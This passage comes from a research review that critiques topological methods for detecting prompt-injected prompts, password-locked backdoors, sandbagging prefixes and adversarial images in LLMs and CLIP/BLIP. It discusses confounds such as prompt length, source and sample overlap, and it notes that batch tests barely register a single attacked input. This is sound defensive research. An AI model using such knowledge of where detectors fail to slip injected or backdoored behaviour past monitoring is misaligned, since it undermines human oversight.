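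The samples also overlap. Each class has 64 samples of 4,096 prompts, or 262,144 draws, but the test set has only about 62,000 prompts across both classes. If half of these are clean, each clean prompt appears in about eight samples, so many prompts must occur in both the training and the test samples. Perfect accuracy is therefore good evidence that these two collections differ, but weaker evidence about a new collection.

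The paper argues for topological methods on grounds other than accuracy, because linear probes separate the two kinds of input without explaining "what distinguishes these representations geometrically". A probe's direction is also specific to one model, whereas a persistence diagram depends only on distances between points, so it can be used to compare models and attacks that have no coordinates in common.

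This is a fair reason to compute persistent homology, but distances in different models have different units, so only quantities without units, such as the number of loops, can be compared directly. A simpler measure might also describe the geometry just as well. Fay and colleagues found that the activation changes caused by poisoned passages are generally further apart in angle than those caused by clean passages, at least in deeper layers. This sign of dispersion can be measured without homology. They also report that the statistics of loops and pieces are strongly correlated. It would be useful to test whether the loops still improve the classification once the average spacing between points is known.

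### Prompt length, wording and source

Besides being an attack, a poisoned prompt is longer than a clean one because it contains an additional task. That task usually comes from a different source than the passage around it.

Abdelnabi and colleagues recognised the problem of length. Their training passages come from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and they added longer, multi-paragraph passages from HotPotQA, another question set, to the validation and test data. This makes it harder for a probe to succeed by length alone, since a long clean prompt can be longer than a short poisoned one. Clean and poisoned prompts still differ in length overall, so averages over a large sample could reflect that difference.

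The difference in sources is an even more obvious concern. The passages and requests in the clean prompts come mostly from question-answering datasets and a list of generic language tasks, while the injected tasks in the test set include harmful questions, coding exercises and jailbreak prompts. The dataset uses a template that asks the model to list the requests it is about to carry out, and records the activations at the last token. A more varied set of requests would plausibly produce a more spread-out cloud of activations, even if every request were harmless and came from the user.

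Some evidence suggests that the linear probe in *Get my drift?* responds partly to how the model interprets the text, not only to its wording. Questions phrased as direct instructions set off the probe more than the same questions did when they occurred naturally in the text. The signal also fell when the prompt warned the model that the text contained instructions to ignore. Nobody appears to have repeated these tests with persistence diagrams.

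The controls in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* mostly address sampling noise. A measure of how the activations spread around each point was almost the same for two sets of clean prompts, and for two sets of poisoned prompts. The text also describes systematic differences between random halves of a mixed pool, where there should be none, but the legend of that plot in the appendix reads "Clean vs Poisoned", which is probably what it shows. A control for wording would insert an ordinary sentence of the same length into each clean passage.

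In the middle layers of LLaMA 3, the same measure of spread was higher than for clean prompts when the model carried out the injected task or ignored it, and lower when the model refused. The increase when the model ignored the task suggests that the measure responds at least partly to the presence of the extra text.

In the backdoor experiment, all of the elicited prompts contain the password and none of the locked prompts do, so the password's text could create a difference between the clouds even if it unlocked nothing. Running both sets of prompts through the model before fine-tuning would show how much of the difference comes from the text alone. There were also only 3,347 questions, so each condition's cloud must have had fewer than 4,096 points or contained repeated points.

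Sample size also matters in the paper's test on adaptive attacks. That test compares attacks from a public competition with 100 clean examples written by another language model, so the two groups have completely different sources and authors. The diagrams have 64 pieces for the clean examples and 50 for the attacks. A Vietoris-Rips diagram has one piece per distinct point, so the clouds were of different sizes, and a smaller cloud tends to have fewer loops. The clean examples had 12 loops and the attacks had 4. The clean loops appeared at a median scale of 69.4 and disappeared at a median scale of 71.6, only 3% later, and one expects loops this brief from scattered points in high dimension.

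Work on smaller models shows how easily text alone can change a diagram. *The Shape of Vulnerability* (Tsai, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) treats each token of a single prompt as a point, with two tokens farther apart the less attention they pay each other. It compares the diagrams with and without an adversarial prefix. The prefix makes the prompt longer, and because a token's attention always sums to 1, the extra tokens change the distances between all the others. The diagrams changed even for several models, including BERT, that predict missing words and were never trained to follow instructions. A prefix asking these models to underperform could hardly have worked as an attack.

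Tsai and colleagues also call their result topological compression, but their loops appear earlier and have shorter lifetimes, and in the sandbagging test more of them exist at once. This is nearly the opposite of the pattern in the larger models. Both measurements may be right because the two papers study different objects, but the shared name makes the results seem to confirm each other.

### Image embeddings and text labels

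CLIP and BLIP are models that turn images and text into points, called embeddings, in a shared space. They classify a photograph by choosing the label whose embedding is most similar to the photograph's.

*Topological Signatures of Adversaries in Multimodal Alignments* (Vu, Zollicoffer and colleagues, 2025) compares the persistence diagram of a set of images with that of the set of labels in two ways. For each dimension, the total persistence loss raises the lifetimes in each diagram to a power α, sums them, and takes the difference between the two sums. The multi-scale kernel loss sums a similarity score over all pairs of points from the two diagrams, with a correction for points near the diagonal.

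Vu and colleagues took 10,000 test images from each dataset, kept those that an attack had successfully changed, and gradually replaced clean images with their adversarial versions. The table counts their results for changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, with five attacks on each model.

| Models and data | Combinations of model and attack | Total persistence loss rises steadily | Kernel loss rises steadily | Kernel loss falls steadily |
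|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | 25 | 23 | 20 | 0 |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 25 | 23 | 0 | 25 |
| BLIP, ImageNet | 15 | 12 | 12 | 1 |

Total persistence is the more consistent measure. The kernel measures similarity, so a rise doesn't necessarily mean that the images and labels have drifted apart, and whether it rises or falls depends on the data and model. Five of the seven exceptions for total persistence involve the fast gradient sign method, the simplest attack. Vu and colleagues suggest that this attack creates new clusters, so that a half-and-half mixture has more clusters than either pure set.

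The label embeddings are fixed in these image experiments, so their total persistence is constant and the loss changes only when the cloud of images does. For pieces with α = 1, total persistence is the length of the minimum spanning tree. An image at the edge of its class, 0.1 from its nearest neighbour, adds 0.1 to the tree. If an attack moves it towards another class but leaves it 0.5 from its nearest neighbour, it adds 0.5. Vu and colleagues propose that this happens because attacks push the image's top score towards a new label without placing the image inside that label's usual cluster. In their simulations, more scattered clusters produced longer trees. They also found that pieces carried most of the useful information, and loops and cavities much less.

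The loss therefore mainly reflects the greater scatter of attacked images and gives little information about alignment between image and text. Greater scatter is also the main finding for poisoned prompts.

To turn this into a detector, Vu and colleagues extend maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical test of whether two batches of images come from the same distribution. The test compares how similar images are within each batch with how similar they are between batches. For each image, they add the gradient of the topological loss, which measures how the loss would change if the image's embedding moved. They compute this gradient by placing the batch among 1,000 clean images for CIFAR, or 3,000 for ImageNet.

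They set the false alarm rate at 5% and ran each test 100 times, with batches of 50 images for CIFAR and 100 for ImageNet. Against projected gradient descent with changes of up to 1/255 per pixel, the total persistence version detected more adversarial batches than the same test without topology, by 3.6 and 8.6 percentage points for two CLIP models and by 1.5 and 16.7 for two BLIP models. At 4/255, the gains were 14.3 and 8.2 points for CLIP and zero for BLIP, where the test without topology already detected every batch. A detection rate near 50% over 100 trials has a standard error of 5 points, so the smallest gains could be due to chance.

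Topology helps when batches are small and the changes are slight. On CIFAR-10 the older test was already close to 100% for many attacks, and with batches of 500 images there is no room for improvement. Los Alamos National Laboratory, where five of the six authors work, announced that the method "consistently and significantly outperformed existing defenses", which is a broader claim than these results support.

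### From a batch to a single input

Both studies classify groups of inputs, but a defender usually has to judge one input at a time. A single prompt gives a single point, which has one connected piece and no loops, so its persistence diagram carries no information.

One could add the new point to a clean reference cloud and see how the persistence diagram changes. In dimension 0, the change mostly reflects the distance from the new point to its nearest neighbour, because the total length of the minimum spanning tree grows by exactly that distance if the point joins as a leaf. Such a detector would flag inputs that lie far from all the clean examples, which can be done without topology. The gradients of Vu and colleagues are a more refined version of this idea. They plot the gradients for 500 individual images, and the distributions for clean and adversarial images visibly differ, but the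 detection rates they report are for whole batches.

These batches were also entirely clean or entirely adversarial. One altered image added to 50 ordinary ones would barely change the batch average, and even if the test detected an attack, it wouldn't identify the image. Batch tests are better suited to checking a day's traffic or a collection of documents for a large number of attacks. The batches could be fairly small for such uses, since samples of 100 prompts were enough for perfect classification at layers 16 and 32 of Mistral 7B.

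In a separate analysis, Fay and colleagues compute diagrams for individual prompts. They plot each neuron as a point in the plane whose coordinates are its activations at one layer and the next, so one prompt gives thousands of points. In early layers of Mistral 7B, the loops have a greater total lifetime for clean prompts than for poisoned ones, but this reverses at around layer 12. The reversal comes at about layer 15 in LLaMA 3 8B, while in Phi-3-mini the clean total stays higher throughout. Randomly shuffling the neurons removed the difference, so it depends on which neurons pair up across layers. The results are averages over 1,000 prompts of each kind, and the paper gives no accuracy for classifying individual prompts. Linear probes already do this with an AUC above 0.99.

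### The boundary stays where it is

None of these measurements concerns a decision boundary. In each comparison, one fixed model processes both the clean and the attacked inputs, so the boundary is the same for both, and a difference between their clouds can't be a difference in the boundary's topology. This is also true of the backdoor experiment, which compares two sets of prompts in the same fine-tuned model.

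CLIP gives an image with embedding x the label whose unit-length text embedding t_i has the largest product x · t_i. These scores are linear in x, so in the embedding space the boundaries are flat and each label's region is convex, with β0 = 1 and no holes, as in the last hidden layer of the narrow networks described earlier. Attacks on CLIP therefore succeed even though these regions have the simplest possible topology, and the persistence diagrams of the attacked images change while the regions do not. The image encoder can give the same regions much more complicated shapes in pixel space, but Vu and colleagues sampled only embeddings and did not choose any to lie on the boundary.
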